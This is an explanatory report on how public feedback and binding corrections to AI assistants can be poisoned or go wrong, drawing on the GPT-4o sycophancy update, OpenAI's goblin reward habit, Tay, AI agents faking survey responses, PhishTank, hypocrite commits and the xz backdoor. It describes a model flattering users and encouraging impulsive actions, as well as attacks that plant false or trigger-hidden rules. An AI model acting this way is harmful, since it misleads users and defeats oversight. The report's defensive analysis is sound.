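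Microsoft had earlier released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, where 15 million people chatted with it. Vanian suggests XiaoIce avoided Tay's problems because it learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably stop people who tried to provoke it. A correction system that works well with hospital staff could likewise fail when the developer opens it to the public.

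### Thumbs-up votes and GPT-4o

Any ChatGPT user could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 used these votes as an additional reward, which helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the same time, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it did not say how much of the problem came from the votes.

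The checks before release failed partly because they had the same bias as the votes. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and judged their reactions partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Those users seemed to like it. If people reward flattery, training on their votes makes a model more flattering, and that flattery then helps it pass a test based on votes. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway.

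OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Changing the system prompt and restoring the earlier model took about two more days, so the episode lasted about five days. OpenAI did not have to identify the harmful votes, because it still had a model that had not been trained on them. Restoring that model also removed any improvements the update had made.

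### OpenAI's goblins

Another of OpenAI's rewards had effects that were much harder to remove. The case involved no corrections from the public, so it is evidence only about how a reward's effects spread. OpenAI's staff designed the reward to make ChatGPT sound more playful when a user selected its "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

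The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from conversations where the reward had never applied. During training, mentions in responses without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions in responses with them.

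OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI used some of those answers as examples in later training. That training made the model more likely to mention goblins, even if they were no longer rewarded. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many such examples, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

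ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was easy to overlook because a single mention does no harm. OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to check for goblins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. The company did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4 showed a larger increase. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Such a filter has to keep legitimate uses, and OpenAI noted that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

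By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that suppressed these mentions. The company also published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back, which shows that the instruction had not removed the habit from the model.

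### Visibility, spread and time to undo

| Incident | How people noticed | How far it spread | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Translator, 2016 | Users saw an offensive translation | The translation of one word | Hours after Microsoft learned of it |
| Grok, February 2025 | Users read the public prompt | Answers about Musk, Trump and misinformation | Immediately after users pointed it out, according to xAI |
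| Grok, May 2025 | Users saw irrelevant public replies | Answers on many unrelated subjects | A few hours in total |
| Malicious agent skills, 2026 | Researchers scanned registries | Everyone who installed them, and copies elsewhere | Months, with some copies still online |
| Tay, 2016 | Users saw offensive public posts | Tay's conversations on Twitter | Less than 16 hours, by shutting it down |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI monitored use and feedback | Conversations on many subjects | About five days from the start of the release |
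| Goblins, reported in April 2026 | Users and staff noticed a growing habit | From one personality to others, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | About four months to find the cause, and longer to remove the habit |

Developers fixed the problem quickly when it was conspicuous and they controlled the only copy, as with Grok's instructions. The malicious skills were not conspicuous, and the developer did not control every copy, so a written rule cannot always be withdrawn quickly. If an AI developer let other companies copy its accepted corrections, a false dose of drug X could likewise remain in their copies after the developer removed it from the original system.

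The GPT-4o incident shows that bad ratings can be quicker to undo than the earlier drug X example assumed. In that example, 500 hostile votes caused more than 1,400 injuries because the developer took 90 days to retrain the assistant. If the developer had restored an older model after five days, there would have been 79 injuries, close to the 60 caused by a false binding fix that lasted three days. But the developer has to notice the problem before the older model is out of date. In the goblin incident, several generations of models had already picked up the habit.

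OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o and its stopgap for GPT-5.5 in Codex were both written instructions, even though rewards had contributed to both problems. So a developer that relies on ratings will probably still want a way to impose a binding fix in an emergency. The Grok incidents are a reason to require a second person to approve even emergency fixes.

These cases are a poor guide to how often corrections go wrong. Journalists report failures that are offensive or funny, and people could recognise most of these at a glance. A dose of 15 mg instead of 10 mg would look normal, which is what an attacker would want. Companies may have repaired the reported mistakes quickly because they were easy to notice, and may take longer to find others.

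The reports also leave out successful corrections. Microsoft may have accepted thousands of good translations for every bad one, and OpenAI says that thumbs-down votes usually indicate a real problem. Without the number of successes, nobody can calculate a failure rate for either kind of correction. Most of the explanations come from the companies themselves, and they did not fully explain the Bing and Tay cases. The binding cases also cannot fairly be compared directly with the rating cases, because no two of these systems received the same false correction by different routes.

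## How common careless and hostile contributors are

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the people who correct a major AI assistant are careless or hostile. The closest evidence is about people who fill in online surveys, rate AI answers for researchers, or report faults in software.

### Careless answers in surveys

Psychologists have long studied people who answer surveys without reading the questions properly. A 2012 study by Meade and Craig estimated that 5% to 15% of responses may show a notable lack of effort, according to *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists. Far more may show it for part of a survey. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik expects 5% to 10% of the data to be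 junk, depending on the platform.

Estimates can vary widely depending on the definition used. In 2022, Webb and Tangney judged that humans had written less than 3% of the responses they collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Sulik objected that they had counted people who never finished the survey and had blamed bots for every failed attention check (a question that tests whether somebody is reading). People also fail these checks when their attention lapses briefly.

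Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated accounts that looked like bots and found people behind them. When these respondents were shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian English name. Litman's team interviewed some of them by video and found a global trade in accounts and survey tips. These people deceive researchers for money, but they have no stake in which answer wins.

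They also answered "yes" more often than "no", perhaps to qualify for more surveys. This can make rare events look common. If a form asked whether drug X had caused a rare side effect, and 5% of respondents ticked "yes" to everything, at least 5% of respondents would appear to have had it.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Rating AI answers is closer to pressing a thumbs-up button, and people often disagree in their ratings. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools matched 81% of human-verified labels in one group of tasks and 76% in another. A language model guided by people and by similar earlier examples matched 93% and 84%, so some of the human errors probably came from gaps in knowledge.

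People also contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where their first preference was slight.

A rough calculation turns this into an error rate. Suppose each person has a fixed preference but presses the wrong button at random with probability ε. Their two choices then match with probability

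$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

This equals 68% when ε is 20%, so one rating in five would be noise. But ten people are a small sample, and some may really have changed their minds.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar contradictions in two public datasets. In one, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to 20% of nearly identical exchanges. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other dataset, 29% of pairs of prompts that differed only in wording received scores more than 15 points apart. The paper's headline figure of 36% also includes pairs that differed in meaning.

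These contradictions also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and personal traits did little to predict them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion about what they are rating. A developer therefore can't eliminate the contradictions by removing a few careless raters.

### Random errors and shared errors

Random errors shrink the margin of a vote but do not normally reverse it. If m is the true margin between two answers and each voter presses the wrong button with probability ε, the expected margin becomes

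$$m' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,m$$

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer the answer with the right dose of drug X, and 20% of all votes flip at random. The right dose loses 14 votes and gains 6, so it still wins 62 to 38, though its margin falls from 40 to 24. Under the training formula used earlier, the assistant would still give the right dose about 99% of the time.

Random errors reduce the number of hostile votes an attacker needs. With 1,000 voters, the result would be 620 to 380, and an attacker could reverse it with 241 votes, instead of the 401 needed without the errors. Random errors also matter more on rare topics. If only three nurses vote on a medicine, and each knows the dose but has a 20% chance of pressing the wrong button, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time.

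Shared errors, such as those from the misprinted leaflet, do not cancel out because they all favor the same wrong answer. If 20% of the voters trust the leaflet, the 70-to-30 result becomes 56 to 44, and if 29% do, the wrong dose wins. By contrast, random errors would have to flip half of all votes to produce a tie.

People who answer surveys at random weaken the correlations between questions, while people who give the same answer to everything can strengthen them, according to *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri's group studied, the errors leaned in one direction, with the less consistent half of the raters scoring prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though the new verdicts were not necessarily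 better.

### Contributors who ask a chatbot

Language models have become a new source of errors shared across contributors. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

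A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to discourage workers from using language models on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Estimated use was 28% when workers had no instructions about it, and fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked them not to use a model and showed them the text as an image, which they could not copy. Of the 31 people the strictest tests caught, only 11 admitted using a model.

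The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they also resembled one another more closely. A chatbot may therefore reduce people's individual mistakes while leaving everyone with the same remaining ones.

AI use has stayed at a similar level. In 2024, 34% of people in a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. Writing a summary is tedious and easy to hand over, so these figures probably overstate how many people would consult a chatbot before pressing a thumbs-down button. Writing a correction is more like writing a summary. If 30% of the voters on drug X asked the same chatbot and it gave them the wrong dose, their votes would be just enough to overturn the 70-to-30 result.

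### AI agents that pose as people

Some contributors may not be people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. It had an invented age, education and income, and it remembered its earlier answers. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It declined 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

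Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each on average. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was leading, because the polls were nearly tied. The right dose of drug X leads by 400 votes, so changing that result would take many more fake votes.

The experiment shows what an agent can do but not how many agents are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that passing the checks in one survey is easier than keeping an account on a managed platform, which also checks participants' history and devices. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their objection matters less for a feedback form that accepts anonymous submissions, because there is no account history to check.

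Estimates of how many agents are already taking surveys disagree:

- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like the work of older, cruder bots than of language models.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform. Among people they tested in person, 2.4% failed.

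Prolific funded the first study and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool made no mistakes in a trial with 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones, but Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test it. The second study's tests may also have flagged people who used a chatbot for help. Both studies found Mechanical Turk far worse than the best platforms. In the first study, differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times more than AI agents did.

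### Telling helpers from trolls

A developer may be able to recognise bad contributors by looking at everything they have submitted. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this at Meta by training a program to recognise unsafe messages. Simulated users supplied about ten messages each and labelled them safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls" of various kinds.

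To filter the data, the researchers trained models on part of it and used them to predict the labels of the rest. One method removed each message whose label disagreed with the prediction. Another also removed every message from any user whose labels disagreed too often, which is similar to weighting people by their accuracy but cruder. The table shows the final program's error rate, which was 4% when every user was a helper.

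| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by message and user | All bad labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Gave mostly random labels | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Sent only subtle unsafe messages and called them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Considering the user's record helped most against trolls who reversed labels or called everything safe. Removing suspicious users without also checking individual messages worked less well. It left many bad messages in place and discarded correct labels, and the error rate against label-reversing trolls was 23%. Even without trolls, filtering raised the error rate slightly, from 4% to 5% or 6%.

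Random labels did about half as much damage as reversed ones, partly because a random label is often right. Trolls who called every message safe did more damage than those who labelled at random, even though they were wrong only about unsafe messages, which made up 10% of the original pool. Their errors were all in the same direction, and the scoring also exaggerated the effect by giving the rare unsafe messages as much weight as the common safe ones.

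Both filters made the program worse against the trolls in the last row. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the training data had no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages. The same gap exists for a rare medicine that no honest person has voted on.

The researchers also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. But a rude user does not necessarily want the chatbot to give wrong answers. As before, considering each user's other messages made the bad ones easier to detect.

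### Wrong rules and exhausted reviewers

Errors in binding fixes accumulate, whereas random votes cancel one another out. If 10% of 1,000 accepted rules are wrong, 100 wrong rules apply in full, and the 900 correct ones do not weaken them. Setting one medicine's dose 5 mg too low does not compensate for setting another's 5 mg too high. If the developer accepts 1,000 more rules with the same error rate and removes none, there will be 200 wrong rules.

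Reviewers can catch many of these errors if they have time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had offered rewards for reports of security flaws and ran short of time to assess them. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing each one took between hours and several days and usually involved several team members. Stenberg later showed an example of a machine-written report that described a faulty function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened.

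LWN, a news site about Linux, describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended its rewards on 1 February 2026.

The false reports to curl then largely stopped, but the workload grew. By April 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the surge in false reports, and many others identified ordinary bugs. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg announced that the project would handle less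 serious reports in public, where more people could help. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, after a rise in AI-assisted changes that some contributors did not seem to understand.

Good submissions can also exhaust reviewers. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) notes that better reports take longer to assess, and quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

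An attacker could exploit this difference by submitting thousands of plausible corrections about common medicines, then adding a false dose of drug X when the reviewers are tired. The nurse's true correction would wait in the same queue.

### Which groups resemble volunteer correctors

Survey respondents are a poor match for volunteers because they answer for money and cannot choose the questions. A nurse who corrects a dose without payment has little reason to make one up, so carelessness may be less common among volunteers than the 5% to 15% found in surveys. But it could also be more common, because good survey platforms screen their participants and an open correction form might not.

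People who rate AI answers for researchers do nearly the same task as users who choose between two answers. But the researchers' raters must also rate exchanges they have no opinion about, whereas a user who volunteers a thumbs-down presumably has a reason. That reason may not be accuracy. Sincere votes can also share a bias, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

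BlenderBot's users were members of the public, like the users of today's assistants, but people may be more inclined to provoke an experimental chatbot than an assistant they rely on for work. The people who report flaws to curl most resemble those who submit written corrections, because both groups choose what to submit and someone else decides whether to accept it. But the rewards attracted careless reporters, and curl's maintainers can often test a claim by running a program, which people who review doses cannot do.

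None of these studies measured how many people would try to get a false answer accepted. Even a very low rate could matter if those people coordinated. If one user in a thousand were hostile, a service with a million users would have 1,000 hostile users, more than twice the 401 needed to reverse the vote on drug X.

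## The record of open projects that accept public edits

Wikipedia, public lists of dangerous websites and open-source software projects have accepted changes from strangers for many years. An accepted change affects everyone who uses the result, as a binding fix to an AI assistant would. These projects have faced vandals, patient attackers and many honest mistakes, and their records also show the drawbacks of their defences.

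### How Wikipedia catches bad edits

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and the change usually appears at once, so the site depends on catching bad edits afterwards. Its software keeps every earlier version of a page, and any editor can restore one in a few seconds. Wikipedians call this a revert. Programs called bots automatically undo much of the obvious vandalism. Volunteers patrol lists of recent changes, and administrators can block repeat offenders or protect a page so that newcomers can't edit it.

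Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, also built a scoring system called ORES. Tran, Champion and colleagues explain in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* that it estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging and how likely its author was to be acting in good faith. The second estimate helps to separate vandals from careless editors, who may improve if somebody explains the mistake.

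English Wikipedia received about 1.8 edits per second in February 2019, or roughly 155,000 a day. Checking each edit for one minute before publication would have taken more than 300 people working eight-hour days.

A public override table for an AI assistant could work in much the same way, with a visible history and a button to undo each entry. The two are less alike when software decides where an entry applies. Editing the Wikipedia article on drug X doesn't change the article on drug Y, but an override entry about drug X may change the assistant's answers about both.

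### What account requirements cost

By some estimates, people without accounts commit as much as 97% of Wikipedia's vandalism, so editors have repeatedly proposed making everyone register. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) measured what happened when 136 wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom, did this. Many of them covered games or television shows. The study compared each wiki's activity in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for existing trends.

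After a typical wiki began requiring accounts to edit, the number of edits that were later reverted fell by 77%, from 44 a week to 10. The number that survived also fell, by 34%, from 617 a week to 409. The wiki therefore lost 208 surviving edits a week and avoided 34 reverted ones, a ratio of about six to one. (Hill and Shaw give seven to one, apparently because they include reverted edits in the total lost.) People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the rule didn't change what they had to do. Hill and Shaw suggest that edits by unregistered visitors had been prompting regular members to improve pages.

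The study had no comparison group of similar wikis, and administrators had asked for the change or at least agreed to it, so other wikis might react differently. Surviving edits rose on 50 of the 136 wikis. Survival is also a lenient test of quality, since trivial edits and unnoticed errors survive too.

A bad edit to a fan wiki wastes a few minutes, but Hill and Shaw accept that requiring accounts could be worthwhile where each bad contribution does great damage. A false dose clearly does, but so can a missed correction. In the earlier invented example, a false dose of drug X caused 20 injuries a day, or 60 before the developer removed it after three days. If the assistant had been giving the wrong dose all along, and nobody else would have reported it for 90 days, turning away the one nurse who noticed would lead to 1,800 injuries. An account requirement is easier to justify when another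 account holder is likely to report the same error soon.

People who want anonymity may be the most likely to refuse to create an account. Wikipedia has tried since about 2005 to block edits through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The blocks sometimes failed, and Tran and colleagues found 11,363 edits that got through between 2007 and 2018. They compared these with edits by three other groups, and had people judge a sample from each group without knowing who had made the edits.

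| Who made the edit | Article edits that others reverted | Sampled edits that judges found not damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41% | 70% |
| Other people without accounts | 30% | 72% |
| Account holders making their first edit | 35% | 65% |
| Account holders with earlier edits | 5.5% | 93% |

Opening an account did not by itself improve newcomers' edits. Experienced editors did far better, perhaps partly because people whose early edits failed had stopped editing.

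Tor users' one distinctive fault was that they were much more likely to fight over a page by repeatedly reverting, or undoing, other people's edits. Wikipedia forbids anyone to revert a page more than three times in a day, but Tor users can evade this rule by changing their apparent address. Tran and colleagues found up to 102 possible violations through Tor, compared with 13 in the other three groups combined. With reverts excluded, Tor users' edits survived about as often as first edits from new accounts.

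These figures are of little use for judging the risk from somebody who wants to insert a false dose, because the judges did not look facts up and gave an edit the benefit of the doubt unless something about it looked wrong. The judges would probably have accepted a change from 10 mg to 15 mg. CDSC's *Tor users*, a post from the research group behind the study, suggests letting Tor users contribute if somebody reviews their edits before publication. For an AI assistant, that would let an anonymous nurse report an error without giving her, or an impostor, direct control over the answer.

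Anonymous contributors may also work where help is most useful. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (2025) found that more experienced Wikipedia contributors, including those without accounts, tend to work on articles whose quality is low for their popularity. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be a common question it answers badly.

### Voting on which websites to block

PhishTank comes closer than Wikipedia to a system in which the public's fixes are binding. A phishing site imitates a bank or shop to steal people's passwords. PhishTank's volunteers submit the addresses of suspected sites and vote on them. After enough votes, the service sends the confirmed addresses to programs that protect users. Voters cannot see the vote count until they have voted, which discourages them from copying one another.

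In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton examined 200,908 submissions made between February and September 2007. Although 3,798 people and organisations took part, two of them supplied 62% of the submissions, and 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. An attacker who recruited a few of the busiest participants could have done great damage, and the project would also have been in trouble if some of them had lost interest.

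The votes were mostly accurate. Moore and Clayton found that PhishTank later reversed 42 of about 176,000 decisions. Of these, 39 had wrongly listed a site as phishing, including the main addresses of eBay and two American banks. Twelve of the 42 had been unanimous. The true number of errors was probably higher, because this count includes only mistakes that somebody disputed. PhishTank also replaced old decisions without keeping a public record, so the researchers had to recheck the entries themselves. Customers would soon notice a block on eBay, but the wrongly listed site more often belonged to an obscure bank or credit union that used an unfamiliar address for its online banking, where fewer people would notice a block.

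Half of PhishTank's submissions took more than about 15 hours of voting to settle, close to the delay for Community Notes. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a company whose employees checked suspected sites. For sites that both found, PhishTank received the address 11 minutes earlier on average but confirmed it about 16 hours later. The company took eight seconds to confirm a site, probably because one employee often submitted and approved it in a single step. That would be fast enough for an urgent correction to a dose, but no second person would check for mistakes.

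Inexperienced contributors made more errors. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. However, banning everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would have excluded 44% of submitters and lost 8,433 genuine reports.

Voters who were often in disputes voted on the same sites as each other about 90 times as often as chance would predict. Part of this overlap follows from the definition, since only 3% of submissions caused any dispute and these voters must have voted on those. Moore and Clayton think the rest more likely came from people making the same mistakes than from a conspiracy, though they could not rule out one person with several accounts.

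Moore and Clayton worried that criminals could manipulate PhishTank by voting to clear their own sites, or by listing honest businesses as phishing to discredit the service. Requiring accounts to vote correctly many times first would hardly slow them down, because 97% of submissions really were phishing and an account that always voted "phish" would be right 97% of the time. Under the weighting formula used earlier, such an account would have a weight of 3.48, more than the combined weight of eight people who are each right 60% of the time. One gang's sites made up 60% of submissions and had such recognisable web addresses that a program could have voted on them automatically. Moore and Clayton do not report that anyone carried out these attacks.

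An AI developer that lets reviewers earn trust on easy corrections would have the same weakness. It could mix in some corrections it knows to be false, so that reviewers can't earn trust by approving everything.

### Repairs that plant a fault

Software projects have to deal with attackers who hide damage in useful repairs. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices, accepts proposed changes, called patches, by email from anyone. Unlike a Wikipedia edit, a patch is published only after a maintainer has reviewed it.

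*On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu, describes "hypocrite commits", small patches that fix a minor fault while creating a serious one. They work because many security flaws need several conditions at once, and existing code often meets all but one. For example, it is a dangerous error for a program to release a piece of memory and then try to use or release it again. A patch that adds a seemingly missing release looks sensible, but it causes this error if another part of the program already releases the same memory. One accepted patch of this kind, apparently written in good faith, added a single line and created a flaw that stayed in the Linux kernel for five years.

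Corrections to an AI system could combine in the same way, as with the two stored entries about tablets of drug X that each looked harmless but together could cause an overdose.

Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the idea on the Linux kernel's maintainers without telling them. According to an LWN article quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the researchers sent five patches from two false accounts. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account, and another was meant to plant a bug but turned out to be valid. The other three contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because they had noticed the bug.

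The experiment therefore did not get a planted flaw into Linux, but this is weak evidence that review works, because an attack that succeeds half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. In their study of past flaws, Wu and Lu estimated that maintainers caught only about 19% of such memory errors when the patch involved parts of the program running at the same time.

Wu and Lu at first defended the experiment, saying they had kept the bad patches within email exchanges and aimed to improve security. But the maintainers had spent unpaid time on patches designed to deceive them. In April 2021, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, conceding that they had studied the community "without obtaining appropriate consent and approval".

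Readers argued about the ethics in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One, who said he had helped raise the original complaint, said that wasting people's time without their consent harms them. Another thought comparisons with medical experiments were exaggerated and pointed out that an intelligence agency could send the same patches and never admit it. Although a real attacker would not ask permission, researchers can ask a project's leaders to approve a test in advance, as Wu and Lu later recommended. An AI company that wanted to test its own reviewers with false corrections could do the same.

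An honest mistake led to the most laborious part of the affair. In April 2021, another developer at the university posted a faulty patch from an experimental bug-finding program. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, took it for a continuation of the attack, banned the whole university and proposed 190 reverts of its earlier work. More than 80 developers helped with the review that followed, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*.

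Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that of the 435 accepted changes examined, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing and later work had already fixed 25 more. The maintainers had kept out the three planted bugs but had accepted at least 64 faulty changes, about 15% of the total, apparently submitted in good faith. Reverting everything from the university would also have removed hundreds of correct changes.

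### The xz backdoor

Kernel maintainers have too little time to check every patch thoroughly, so they must rely partly on trust in the sender, according to *An update on the UMN affair*. The attack on the compression tool xz exploited that kind of trust. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan did diligent, useful work on the project for more than two years and eventually became a maintainer, with the power to approve changes.

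In the summer of 2022, three invented identities, including Jia Tan, pressed the tool's creator, Lasse Collin, to hand over control, according to sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit*. In this Sybil attack, false accounts made one person's demand look like the impatience of a community. The attack involved no voting, so a developer who limits each account to one vote would not prevent similar pressure on an employee who approves corrections.

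Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in a part of xz that some versions of Linux load when they handle remote logins. It activated only on a secret command from the attacker and was otherwise meant to go unnoticed. Part of it was in the packages that the project distributed but not in the public code that outside reviewers would normally read. Similarly, in July 2025, xAI's published prompts for Grok lacked a line that the running system used. Public review of an AI system's corrections is useful only if somebody confirms that the system is running the version people reviewed.

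Freund (2024) revealed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He had noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, were taking an unusual amount of processor time, and he traced the cause to xz. According to Linux Compatible, the affected systems were mostly very new or continuously updated. Many other systems had not yet adopted the new version, so the delay before general release protected them.

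Freund noticed a side effect of the secret command, not the command itself. A false rule about drug X might have no such side effect, like the edits made with WISE in *EditRisk-Bench*.

### What made repair cheap or expensive

Mistakes are easiest to repair when each change is separate. A Wikipedia editor can restore an old version of a page without touching any other page. In the kernel, people had to review even the reverts that Kroah-Hartman considered easy, because removing an old repair can bring back the fault it fixed. A developer who stores each correction as its own entry, and records which later entries depend on it, can repair mistakes almost as easily as a Wikipedia editor can. Ratings can't be undone this way once a model has been trained on them.

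Delay costs more in a medical assistant than in xz, where most people could safely keep using the old version. Suppose the developer holds every correction to drug X for one day. If the correction is true and the assistant's existing answer is wrong, the wait causes 20 injuries. If the correction is false and reviewers catch it during that day, the wait prevents the 60 injuries that it would otherwise have caused. With a share q of corrections false, the delay saves more people than it harms only if

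$$60q > 20(1-q)$$

which requires more than a quarter of corrections to be false, even if reviewers catch every one. At a more plausible 10%, the delay prevents 6 injuries per correction on average and causes 18.

The developer can improve this balance by having the assistant withhold the disputed dose and send patients to a pharmacist while somebody checks it. Attackers could abuse this by disputing correct answers, so the developer would need to limit how often one person can trigger it. Delay also achieves nothing by itself. The xz backdoor was found because people were already using the new version and one of them investigated.

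### Errors that few people see

Wikipedia's record may seem too encouraging, because a wrong page is visible to everyone who opens it, while a bad rule in an AI system may show only on rare questions. The objection is partly right, but rarity does less harm than it first seems to. Suppose each person who receives a wrong answer recognises and reports it with probability r. The average number of people who receive it up to the first report is then

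$$\frac{1}{r}$$

however often the question comes up. If r is one in a thousand, a false dose reaches 1,000 people on average, and at one injury per 100 wrong answers it causes ten injuries. With 2,000 questions a day about drug X, this takes half a day. With two questions a day about a rare medicine, it takes 500 days, but the expected number of injuries before the first report is the same.

When an error goes uncorrected for a long time, other systems can copy it, and people may base further corrections on it. An attacker can also enter false doses for 100 rare medicines, each of which needs its own report, and cause about 1,000 injuries before patients have reported all the false doses.

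The larger difference between a wiki and an assistant is probably in r. A Wikipedia reader can open the page's history and see that somebody changed a dose yesterday. Patrollers check the list of edits, so they may catch the change before any reader does, even on a page almost nobody visits. A patient using an assistant sees one private answer, with no sign that it has changed. If r fell to one in 10,000 as a result, the same false dose would cause 100 injuries before the first report.

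Developers can recover some of Wikipedia's advantage by publishing every accepted correction with the old answer, the new answer and a sample of the questions it affects. A pharmacist could then find a false dose of a rare medicine without asking the system about that medicine. This works for corrections stored as written rules, but not for those made by editing weights or pooling votes.

People may miss a rule's full effect even when the rule is public. The one-line flaw in Linux was in public code for all five years, and the people who read it thought it was a reasonable repair. Rules with a secret trigger are even harder to detect, because no ordinary user ever receives the wrong answer and r is effectively zero. Somebody has to examine the rule itself to find them. For xz, that would have meant opening the distributed package and comparing it with the public code.
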